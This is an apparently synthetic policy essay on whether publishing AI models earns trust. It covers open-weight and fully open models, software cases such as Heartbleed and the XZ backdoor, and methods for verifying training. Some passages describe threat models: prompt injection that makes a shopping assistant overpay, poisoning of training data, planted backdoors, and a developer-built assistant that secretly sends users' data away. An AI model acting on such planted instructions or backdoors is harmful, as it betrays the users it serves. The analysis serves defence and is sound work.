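# Open release as a ground for trust in AI systems, and whether unexplainable systems should be deployed

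## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Governments, researchers and the public demand transparency and explainability from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Transparency is how much people outside a system's developer can find out about it. Explainability is whether anyone can say why the system produced a particular output, such as a decision to refuse a loan.

The demands for openness and explanation have each led to a policy claim. The first is that publishing a model gives people good reason to trust it. The second is that a system whose outputs nobody can explain should not be deployed. Both claims have prominent supporters, and both leave much unspecified.

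### The claims in their supporters' words

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, argued for openness when he opened the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. In the official English text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he called transparency the greatest safeguard and cited the proverb that sunlight is the best disinfectant. He said that some countries and companies regard AI as a strategic asset to develop confidentially, whereas India believes that AI will benefit the world only when people share it. He reasoned that once developers open the code of their systems, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better".

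At the summit's session for leaders, Modi asked for a "glass-box approach instead of a black-box approach". His surrounding remarks, in PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, show that he wanted AI platforms to keep their safety rules clear so that others could see and verify them. That is narrower than a demand to see inside the models, which is how the phrase sounds out of context. A company could meet his request without releasing its model, by publishing the rules and letting outsiders check that it follows them. It could also publish an entire model and have no safety rules at all. Open code and visible rules are therefore separate requests, and agreeing with Modi about one does not commit someone to the other.

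A select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, put the claim about explanation more bluntly in *AI in the UK* (April 2018). It judged it "not acceptable to deploy" an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee recognized that this would be a problem for deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of processing, because often even their developers could not tell which factors had led to a decision. It accepted that its rule might mean delaying particular uses of these systems until someone found an alternative. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are also deep neural networks, so what the 2018 report seems to treat as a difficult special case now includes the best-known AI products in the world.

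The committee gave no measure of "substantial", but its witnesses named areas where they thought systems needed to be highly intelligible: courts, healthcare, personal loans and insurance, autonomous vehicles, and weapons. What counts as "satisfactory" depends on who is asking, as the committee recognised. An investigator working out why a self-driving car crashed wants a far more detailed answer than an owner wondering why it chose a particular route. The demand that the system itself generate the explanation is also odd, because a chatbot in 2026 will write a plausible rationale for almost any decision, whether or not the rationale is true, and the committee can hardly have meant to accept that.

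Some witnesses disagreed with the principle. Seven academics from the University of Edinburgh thought it more feasible to license critical systems on their results in standardised tests, regardless of their internal mechanism. The British government also had reservations. According to *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, ministers replied two months later that too much emphasis on transparency might deter the development of deep learning, and that in healthcare the likely benefits had to count against broad transparency requirements. The committee had asked for explanations, but the reply, at least in this summary, was about transparency. The terms are often confused, and the committee complained that its own witnesses had sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

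### Weights, training data, pipeline, deployment

A large language model is a program that takes in some text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, using learned numbers called the model's *weights*. A training program, not a person, sets these numbers, which start out roughly random. The program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights determine what the trained model computes, and anyone with a copy of them and strong enough hardware can run it.

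The *training data* is the material a model is trained on. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich review of research on openness and security, includes the data from every stage of training: general text for the long first stage, then specialized material such as computer code or mathematics, examples of good answers, and pairs of answers with the better one marked. Some of this data is the output of other language models.

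The *training pipeline* is the code, settings and procedures that turn data into weights. It includes the programs that filter the data and remove duplicates, the programs that train and test the model, and the documentation. Developers may add their logs and intermediate versions of the model, but Zingg and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on which of these a pipeline must include to count as open.

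Modi's word "codes" therefore describes only part of what a developer can publish. People write the pipeline, and other people can read and correct it, but an automatic process produces the weights, which are harder to read.

*Deployment* means putting a system to work on real cases, as when a bank lets a model rank loan applications. A developer who publishes a model's weights has released it, but each bank or hospital that downloads it decides for itself whether to deploy it. Deploying the same model can therefore be defensible in some places and indefensible in others. The committee's wording allows for this, since it spoke of delaying deployment for particular uses and did not propose banning a technology.

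A deployed system may also leave the decision to a person. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. More often a system supports a person who decides, for example in detecting child abuse. He wanted the law to cover those cases too, as French law already did for public bodies. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid any duty to explain by having an employee click "approve".

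### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers can publish or withhold the weights, the data and the pipeline separately. This gives eight possible combinations, but most models that people use fall into three groups.

A *closed* model is one whose developer publishes none of the three. Customers use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answer. Claude Opus, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. Outsiders can try inputs and study the outputs, but they have to rely on what the company tells them for the rest.

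An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is open-weight, although its training data and pipeline are not public. People who download such a model can run it on their own machines, examine its internal activity and change its behaviour by training it further, but they cannot look up what it was trained on. *AI openness*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the OECD's *AI Openness: A Primer for Policymakers* put open-weight models at more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025.

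A *fully open* model, such as Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, comes with its weights, its pipeline and all or most of its training data. Outsiders can also search the data, for instance to see whether it contains the questions from a well-known test. If it does, a high score on that test would mean little.

"All or most" hides some awkward cases. Zingg and colleagues, who call this group "fully transparent", place NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 in it although NVIDIA withholds some training data that it has no right to redistribute. Some developers publish a list of web addresses in place of the data itself, and the pages behind those addresses can change or vanish. A developer may also publish text that a closed model generated, so that a fully open model has a closed one among its ingredients. There are in-between models as well: Spain's ALIA has open weights and an open pipeline but closed data. The authors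 found no notable model with closed weights and open data. (Whether any of these groups deserves the name "open source" is a dispute of its own.)

### Published is one thing, explained is another

From here on, *transparency* means the availability of information about a system to people outside its developer. An *explanation* is an account, understandable to a stated audience, of why a system produced an output or behaves as it does. One can exist without the other, which is easiest to see in credit scoring, where the systems are simple enough to understand quickly.

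SCHUFA is the credit bureau whose report most people in Germany need to rent a flat or take out a loan. Its old score used 250 criteria, and critics had long called the method opaque (IamExpat, *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*). In March 2026 SCHUFA replaced it with one based on twelve criteria, each of which earns points, according to the consumer-finance publisher Biallo (2026). Consumers can see the criteria and calculate the score themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA advertises it as the world's first completely transparent credit score.

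A scorecard of this kind is also a model with weights, only very few of them. If $x_i$ is a person's record on criterion $i$, and $p_i$ is the table that converts that record into points, the score is

$$S = p_1(x_1) + p_2(x_2) + \dots + p_{12}(x_{12}).$$

Explaining a scorecard's result means looking at the points that make up the total. Suppose an applicant needs 550 points and gets 520, having lost 60 for a missed payment. The application failed because of the missed payment, since without it the total would have been 580. The applicant can follow this explanation and check it against the published table.

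If the lender keeps the same card in a drawer, a clerk can still do the sum and tell the applicant about the 60 points. The explanation is as good as before, except that the applicant has to take the clerk's word for it. SCHUFA's earlier practice came fairly close to this. Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) reported that SCHUFA launched an online simulator in October 2022 to show in seven steps how the most important factors affect creditworthiness, while keeping the formula secret. The comparison is loose, because showing how factors generally raise or lower scores is not enough to explain one person's actual result.

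Language models have the opposite problem. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4, give it a loan application and record every multiplication that leads to its answer. That record is in a sense complete, but it is useless to the applicant and nearly useless to an expert, because the individual numbers do not stand for anything as recognisable as a missed payment. Zingg and colleagues describe this as the lack of a clear semantic link between a model's weights and its behaviour, and contrast it with software, which people design so that other people can read it. Outsiders do not get even the numbers for a closed model such as Claude Opus. The developer's staff have them but find them just as hard to read.

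| | Outsiders can inspect it | The owner keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can explain its outputs** | Published points-based scorecard (SCHUFA's score since March 2026) | Secret scorecard (roughly, SCHUFA's score before that) |
| **Its outputs are largely unexplained** | Open-weight language model (DeepSeek V4) | Closed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable (Claude Opus) |

All four cells contain examples, so neither property implies the other, and a law that requires one does not guarantee the other. DeepSeek V4 would satisfy a law requiring developers to publish their weights, but publication would not bring anyone closer to explaining its decisions. If a law instead required lenders to give reasons, a lender could comply while using a secret scorecard, and nobody outside the lender could confirm that the reasons were the real ones.

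The House of Lords committee distinguished technical transparency from explainability. It noted that access to a system's source code will not necessarily reveal why the system made a particular decision, and it quoted the statistician David Spiegelhalter's warning that telling "everybody everything" can be actively unhelpful. It thought explainability would usually be more useful to citizens and consumers. But it considered technical transparency imperative in some safety-critical settings, and wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent kinds of AI there, even if they were less accurate.

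Publication still gives more people the chance to look for an explanation and to check one. Researchers who have a model's weights can probe its internal activity in ways that customers who use it through an API cannot, and an applicant with the published card can catch a clerk who gets the sum wrong. Whether an explanation can be found depends on the system and on the state of the science.

### Trust and trustworthiness

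The openness claim also depends on the meaning of *trust*. Trust is an attitude that people have towards a system or its maker, while *trustworthiness* is the property of deserving that attitude. Either can exist without the other, and in much policy writing "building trust" means encouraging the attitude.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) objected to that aim in *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk at TEDxHousesOfParliament. She challenged the common view that trust is in decline and that society must rebuild it. Her counterexample was Bernard Madoff, the financier who stole the savings of clients who trusted him. The proper aim, O'Neill argued, is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", with more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. Trustworthiness and people's ability to judge it therefore come first.

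On this view, a model does not deserve more trust because people feel comfortable with it, or less because they complain. SCHUFA's new score drew complaints within days. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected accounts from people whose rating had dropped though they could see no change in their finances. One of them, whose case the Bavarian consumer centre recorded on 24 March, called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Because a consumer body gathered these complaints, they don't show how common the reaction was. They do show that a company can publish a formula simple enough to work out at home and still fail to win over the people it scores. Some of them may not have looked at the table. Others may have understood the sum and objected to the points, which can be unfair even when the scorecard is published and fully explained.

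The opposite error, trusting the untrustworthy, is more dangerous for AI. In a lecture on auditing, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill remarked that misplaced trust is worthless to those who place it, though it can be valuable to people who dupe others. In her view, audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. The same standard applies to the release of a model. If people trust a model because it is called "open", a careless or dishonest developer can gain their trust just by uploading it. Publication gives people a reason to trust a model only if it lets someone tell a good model from a bad one, so that a developer with something to hide would run a real risk of discovery.

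## The argument that open release earns trust

Supporters of open release believe that it creates this risk of discovery. Their argument is that anyone can look, so a developer cannot hide much for long. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Outsiders can inspect what the developer releases.
2. Competent outsiders do inspect it.
3. Inspection reveals serious faults.
4. Someone repairs the faults that inspectors find, or the fear of discovery deters developers from causing them.
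5. What people use is what the inspectors saw.

All five have to hold, at least roughly. For example, expert inspection of one file doesn't help someone who runs a different one. The later section on hidden behaviour covers whether inspection reveals serious faults, and the section on checking developers' claims covers whether people use the same system that was inspected. Money and incentives partly determine whether anyone inspects a system and what happens when they find a problem, and the software industry has decades of experience with this.

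### Many eyes in software

Open-source software is software whose source code (the text that programmers write) anyone may read, change and share. Eric Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, gave its supporters their best-known motto: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, whose Linux operating system was the work of several thousand part-time developers. The longer version, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who sees the fix, and that finding the problem is the bigger challenge.

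Raymond thought that more users find more bugs because each of them stresses the program in a different way, and that the effect is stronger when those users are also developers. He did not picture crowds reading code line by line, and the bugs he had in mind were honest mistakes rather than sabotage.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter dated 24 July 2026, uses the same history to argue for open-weight AI. It begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and the software that grew out of their movement and now supports most of the internet.

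OpenSSL, which encrypts data such as passwords and payments on the way to websites, is part of that inheritance. In April 2014 the public learned of a serious fault in it, called Heartbleed. A missing check let a stranger request more data than a server should have returned and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory. In *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, the security expert Bruce Schneier traced the mistake to a German graduate student who worked on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer in 2011, and to a British consultant who approved the change. According to the Swiss university EPFL, the fault entered the software in 2012, so anyone could have read the faulty code for about two years before the announcement.

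Few people were reading OpenSSL's code. The Register (2014) reported that millions of people relied on OpenSSL, which had a core team of four volunteers. The foundation that supported them received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some contract income, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014). Raymond himself said in Business Standard's *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web* that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs".

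Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* noted that Linus's Law applies only if enough people keep looking. That is a fair defence of the law, but it is less comforting to users, who generally find out whether enough people were looking only after something has gone wrong.

Repair went better at first. ADTmag called the OpenSSL team's fix surprisingly fast for such a small group, but every operator of an affected server still had to install it. Researchers who studied the aftermath told a Chaos Computer Club congress that patching levelled off after two weeks despite worldwide publicity. They contacted the administrators of more than 500,000 unpatched systems, which raised the patching rate by nearly 50%.

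The XZ case of 2024 was sabotage of XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent years winning the maintainer's trust, became a maintainer too, and added a backdoor, hidden code that would probably have let an intruder into other people's machines. CyberScoop's *Zero trust* reports suspicions that a state was behind the name.

Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how he found the backdoor. He was not a security researcher and had not been reviewing the code, but he noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. In his measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to its cause and published his findings on 29 March, before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions.

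Reading the public source would not have been enough to catch the backdoor, because one part of it existed only in the packaged release files and the attacker had disguised most of the rest as test data. Openness had also given the attacker a way in, since the project accepted work from a stranger. Once Freund was suspicious, though, openness was very useful. He could trace the problem through other people's code, a second developer isolated the injected part, and a third wrote a script to detect vulnerable machines. *Lessons from XZ Utils*, published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the open ecosystem with letting a developer spot the attack, but added that "next time, we may not be as lucky."

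Two famous cases are too few to show how open software compares with closed software in general. Zingg and colleagues, whose ETH Zurich review criticizes the software analogy, cite an empirical comparison that found no significant difference between the two in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. If that is right, publishing source code lets competent people investigate a program but does not by itself make the program safer. Someone still has to pay those people, or they have to volunteer.

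### What AI developers publish, and who looks

The argument can fail at its first premise for language models, because developers decide how much outsiders can see. Many supporters of openness agree that releasing only the weights is not enough. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, makes the fully open Olmo models. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers also need the data, code, evaluations and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), so that they can examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on the developer's assurances.

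James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that people who download a model's weights still cannot see how the developer built it, what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does. He calls this kind of release "open distribution". In his view, only fully open source AI lets people decide whether they can trust a model and build on it.

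Outside researchers have used this extra material from Ai2. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights and training data to study demographic bias in clinical applications, and to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. A group from Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. Others searched the training data while investigating how models reason about drug names.

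These are real inspections by competent people, and the study of paraphrased questions could not have been done with weights alone. But Ai2 chose these examples to promote its own approach, and they concern a model family that exists largely for research. According to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face now hosts over two million models, and hardly any of them are likely to get that sort of attention. As with software, competent outsiders probably inspect some prominent or scientifically convenient models, while a typical upload gets little or no scrutiny.

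Supporters of full openness also disagree about training data. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, defines Open Source AI by four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Developers must release the training code and, where the law allows, the full training dataset. Where the law does not allow them to release the data, they may instead describe its composition, sources and cleaning in detail. HAI's standard, the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, similarly accepts thorough documentation that outsiders can audit.

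Zingg and colleagues consider this looser use of "open data" insufficient. Ai2's *More than open* also treats access to the training data as essential. The exception has a sensible purpose, since without it nobody could build an open source model on, say, hospital records. But the critics are right about trust, because outsiders cannot search a description for test questions or planted text, and they have to believe the developer that the description is accurate. A model might legally qualify as open source and still leave its users with little to check.

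Other uses of the label are harder to defend. A company can publish the weights, withhold the data and code, and still call the result "open", as the HAI article points out. A model whose licence forbids certain uses lacks the first freedom the Open Source Initiative requires, however much its developer publishes. Zingg and colleagues report that most models whose developers claim transparency are merely open-weight, and that even some supposedly fully open ones have poor records of where their data came from. They add that regulation such as the European Union's AI Act sometimes reduces obligations for models with an open-source licence, so the label can bring a model less scrutiny. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched an openness index that December, no model reached the full score. Ai2's OLMo led, while OpenAI had released its gpt-oss models with open weights and a permissive licence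 but disclosed little else.

The most detailed measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their main model, what the model is like and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies, which averaged 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The drop from 2024 is partly due to the team changing the indicators and making several of them stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

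| Company or group | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM (open-weight; the highest score) | 95 |
| IBM and AI21 Labs (open-weight), average | 81 |
| All thirteen companies, average | 41 |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | 32 |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open-weight), average | 30 |
| Alibaba (open-weight) | 26 |
| xAI and Midjourney (closed; the lowest score) | 14 each |

The published averages are roughly 50 for the five open-weight developers and 35 for the other eight. Much of that gap is due to IBM. Without it, the open-weight average would be about 39, so whether a company lets people download its model is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. The index also measures only disclosure, so a company could in principle score 95 by candidly describing a bad model.

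### What remains to be trusted in a fully open model

Zingg and colleagues also dispute the stronger claim that publishing everything would be enough. They begin by distinguishing four kinds of people who might make a model misbehave. An *inference-time adversary* can only write inputs, for example to get instructions for a weapon, or to hide text on a product page that makes a shopping assistant buy the more expensive item. An *external model poisoner* plants harmful text where developers are likely to collect training data, or passes off an altered copy of a model as the original. A *malicious insider* works for an honest developer and might slip in training examples that make a model write insecure code. A *malicious developer* controls everything, and could build an assistant that secretly sends users' data to the developer.

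All four have counterparts in software. Jia Tan, for example, was an insider in this sense. Open code can help against each of them, but the paper argues that openness does not help in the same way with language models, because they differ from software in four ways.

Programs are often reproducible, meaning that programmers can rebuild them from their source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the copy that people download. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because retraining is very expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights even from identical data and code.

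Open models are also hard to inspect. Their weights are hard to read, and their training data is too vast to examine in depth. Freund could trace a half-second delay to particular pieces of code, but someone who gets a strange answer from an open model has no comparable trail to follow. Fewer people have the expertise to try, which weakens the premise that competent outsiders inspect what is released. The paper concedes that unreadability can hinder attackers too, since they cannot be sure in advance what their poisoned data will do.

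Models also differ from software in whom a flaw harms and how it can be repaired. A software flaw usually harms the people who run the software, or their customers, so they have a reason to install the fix. But when someone uses a model to plan an attack, the victims may never have used the model, and the attacker has a reason to keep the flawed version.

The comparison of what users have to take on trust comes out as follows, in shortened form:

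| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What users take on trust** | Everything about how the developer built it; that the API runs the advertised model; that updates will not change its behaviour | That the weights came from the published data and pipeline; that the data contains no concealed backdoors; the makers of any closed models that helped to produce it | Little in principle; in practice, the build tools, the other software it relies on and the quality of review |
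| **What users can check** | Its answers, and its scores on tests that they rerun | All of that, plus the pipeline code, the data, the weights and parts of the training | The code itself, and whether the program matches it |
| **What a dishonest developer must get past** | Users' complaints, safety tests and any compulsory audits | All of that, plus inspection of the data, code and weights | Code reviewers, tests and scans of the build |

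The authors conclude that transparency does not remove the need to trust the developer. That is convincing, but their comparison also supports the more modest claim that users have to take less on trust with a fully open model than with a closed one, and that a dishonest developer would have to hide more. Users who run the model themselves know, for instance, that nobody has secretly swapped it for a cheaper one. However, the comparison may overstate the benefits in both open columns because, as the authors say, it covers what users can do and not what they are likely to do. With OpenSSL, there was a large gap between what users could do and what they did.

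Some parts of an open release work like open-source software. People write the pipeline code, so many readers can improve it in the ordinary way. Zingg and colleagues note that some models on Hugging Face have come with malicious loading scripts. A reviewer could flag these, as well as code that feeds data to a model in an order chosen to corrupt it. The young minds Modi refers to could therefore do useful work on the "codes" he wants companies to open. But reading the code would not prove that the developer used it to train the model. Opening it would also help attackers, because someone who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned text that passes the filter.

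### Why a model is hard to patch

A missing check caused Heartbleed. Once someone found the flaw, a programmer could add the check, others could confirm that it fixed the flaw, and operators could install the new version through existing channels. Most security fixes change only a few lines of code.

A language model's faults can't be fixed by correcting lines of code. Suppose researchers discover that an open model gives dangerous advice whenever a request is written as a poem. No single weight contains a rule such as "trust poems" that the developer could delete. The developer can train the model on more examples in which it refuses (*fine-tuning*) or try to make it forget the harmful material (*unlearning*), and both cost much less than building a new model. According to Zingg and colleagues, however, neither method reliably removes a vulnerability, and sometimes they only make it harder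 to detect. A tester who tries the same poem and gets a refusal could then reasonably conclude that the fault is gone, even though another kind of poem might still trigger it.

The only certain way to remove a particular vulnerability, the authors say, is to train a new model from scratch, and few developers will do that for each discovery. Even a new model trained on clean data can produce unsafe answers, because it generates text that nobody has written before. The cost of training also separates AI from ordinary open-source projects. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software prospers on contributed labour, whereas training a model also requires a great deal of hardware and energy. Volunteers who have time to fix a program are less likely to have a data centre.

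Fixes for open-weight models are also hard to distribute. These models have no established update channel, some run on machines without an internet connection, and many users have altered their copies, so a patch might not work or might undo their changes. A closed model is just as hard to fix, but its developer can put a filter in front of it, watch for abuse or replace it for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can publish a filter but cannot make anyone use it. On this premise, open release can leave the public worse off than a closed service with an attentive developer.

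Finding faults in open models is still worthwhile. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in language models, including closed ones, comes from work on open-weight models. Users who learn of a fault can add their own safeguards or switch models. In these cases inspection improves people's choices and perhaps later models, but it does not repair the copies people already have, and Linus's Law was largely about repair.

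### Whether the fear of discovery is enough

Defenders of openness have a reply that does not depend on repair. Even a slightly higher risk of detection, they can say, may keep a developer honest, just as occasional ticket inspections keep most passengers honest. In its simplest form, a developer who is tempted to cheat will decide against it if

$$p \times q \times L > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance that someone discovers the cheating, $q$ the chance that they can then show who was responsible, $L$ what the developer would lose and $G$ what it stands to gain. With invented figures, a company that could gain \$10 million and lose \$10 billion should stay honest if its overall chance of exposure, $p \times q$, is more than one in a thousand. A large company with a valuable reputation might therefore behave well even though hardly anyone checks.

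Zingg and colleagues doubt that the deterrent effect is strong. If a software company publishes source code that differs from the program it ships, anyone who rebuilds the program can find the mismatch. Nobody can make that comparison for a large model, so $p$ may be tiny. They also point out that $q$ is low, because a developer whose data turns out to contain a backdoor can plausibly say that a stranger planted it on the web. The potential loss is large for IBM but close to nothing for someone who uploads a model under a false name. Jia Tan spent years on an attack in an open project despite the risk of exposure. Zingg and colleagues also worry that people who count on deterrence will feel safer than they are.

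The deterrent seems strongest where checking is easy. Anyone can search a published dataset for a copyrighted book or a private address, which makes it much easier to prove that the developer used it. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led to a decline in open training data, and that some developers now release only part of theirs. As long as publication is voluntary, the developers with most to fear from inspection can avoid it. Those who publish their data anyway have accepted a risk that others declined, which is some evidence in their favour.

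## Checking that a model is what its developer says it is

If a researcher searches the published training data of a fully open model and finds nothing wrong, that is good evidence about the model only if the developer trained it on that data. It reassures customers only if the service they pay for runs that model. Outsiders therefore need to check both that the published data and pipeline produced the published weights and that those weights produce the answers people get.

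### Why retraining does not settle the matter

Programmers who rebuild software to check it against the official copy rely on *reproducible builds*. They need the same tools and settings as the developer, and the project must have removed accidental differences, such as the time of day that some tools write into a file. They can then compare the two copies by their *hashes*. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. One person who finds a mismatch can warn everyone else. This check could have exposed the XZ backdoor, because a copy of XZ Utils built from the public repository would have lacked the part that existed only in the packaged release files.

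Retraining a language model does not give such a match, even when the developer is honest, because of the way computers round numbers. In double precision, a common format for numbers with a fractional part, a computer keeps about sixteen significant digits and rounds after every operation. The grouping of a sum can then change its result:

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

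The computer works in binary and cannot store 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly. In the upper line, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and some of that error remains after the computer adds 0.3. In the lower line, 0.2 + 0.3 happens to round to exactly 0.5, and no error shows. Addition on a computer, unlike ordinary addition, is not *associative*, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the result.

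Training a model involves enormous numbers of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of this work, splits each sum across thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the parts. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, observe that different GPUs often add in different orders, which can change the rounding, so an auditor who repeats the training cannot simply compare weights with the trainer's. Tiny differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", but according to Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, this only guarantees the same result on the same machine. An auditor who gets different weights on different hardware therefore cannot tell whether the developer cheated or the chips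 rounded differently.

### Proofs of training

Researchers have looked for evidence that an outsider could check without needing a full retraining to produce the same model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case of a thief who copies a finished model and claims to have trained it. The real developer keeps a log of checkpoints saved during training. A verifier reruns some of the stretches between checkpoints and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the saved ones. The thief has no such log, and the scheme was meant to ensure that faking one would take at least as much work as training the model honestly.

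Proof-of-learning is vulnerable to forgery because the verifier has to tolerate some rounding error. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented forged logs that passed verification, and suggested tightening the tolerance late in training, when honest errors are smaller. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) then produced forgeries that worked under many different verification settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones had. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how training works. The method is also poorly suited to detecting hidden data, because it is meant to show that someone did the work of training, and a backdoor that needs only a few documents would hardly change the amount of work.

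Cryptography offers a much stronger guarantee. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that it has carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private data it used. Such a proof could establish that a model's final weights came from running a stated algorithm on stated starting weights and a stated dataset. Users would have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the developer or the maker of its chips. The developer could keep the data secret, provided it had committed to that data beforehand by publishing something like a hash.

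The obstacle is the amount of computation the developer must do to generate a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds per proof for models with slightly more than a billion weights on 512 tokens (fragments of text), and about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Those times are for a "forward certificate", which covers the model's calculation of its predictions but not the calculation of how to adjust the weights during training. Even without that second step, a training set of 400 billion tokens, which is small by current standards, would contain 781 million passages of 512 tokens. If each passage took 50 seconds and the times simply added up, one prover would need more than 1,200 years.

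Fine-tuning is easier to prove, particularly when it adjusts only a small set of additional weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) measured about 17 seconds of proving per training step in its less compute-intensive configuration. A laptop could check the proof for a step in under 8 milliseconds and the final proof for the run in about 180 milliseconds. This is useful because one developer does the slow work of proving and any number of users can check the result. But a proof of fine-tuning starts from an existing model and does not show where that model came from.

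In *attested training*, the developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot interfere with what runs there. Zingg and colleagues describe a procedure in which the hardware, at launch, measures the code it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds hashes of the data it uses and the weights it produces. Anyone with the published data, pipeline and weights can compare them with the signed report, and the developer cannot alter the code or data without invalidating the report.

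Users then have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and trust that nobody can break into the protected area, for example by deducing its contents from side effects such as timing. For most models this is probably an improvement, since a chip maker has little reason to help a small laboratory lie about its training data. It would help less if NVIDIA's chips attested to NVIDIA's own Nemotron models. So far researchers have shown that attested training is viable only for fine-tuning and small models, although manufacturers have begun to extend these protected environments from ordinary processors to GPUs.

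### Open-1B, a training run that others can replay

Gensyn, a company that builds systems for verifying AI computations, addressed the rounding problem with Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The company released the model in September 2026, along with everything an outsider should need to repeat any step of its training exactly. Training on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs across six machines. It consisted of 80,957 steps, each of which processed one batch of text and adjusted the weights once.

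To make the steps repeatable, Gensyn had to remove every accidental difference between computers' results. Its RepOps library adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip. Some chips calculate $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. Random numbers come from a formula that depends only on a starting value and a position in the sequence, because each manufacturer's generator produces different numbers.

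Repeating a training run exactly requires the same order of data as well as the same order of sums. Training software normally divides text according to the number of GPUs, so one computer would process it in a different order from a cluster of 48. Gensyn defined a single sequence of passages that does not depend on the hardware, and each GPU takes its share from it.

At every step, the training program computes a hash of the batch of text, the weights, the proposed adjustments and the running averages used to make them. Gensyn publishes these hashes. An auditor's computer can then replay a step by doing the work of the 48 GPUs one after another, combining their results in the order the cluster used, and hashing the outcome. Donaghy and colleagues say that this works on ordinary processors, consumer NVIDIA cards and Apple computers. The main advantage over proof-of-learning is that the hashes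 must match exactly, which leaves no tolerance for a forger to exploit. The run stopped and restarted several times, and after each restart Gensyn used the same check, comparing the hashes of the steps it had repeated.

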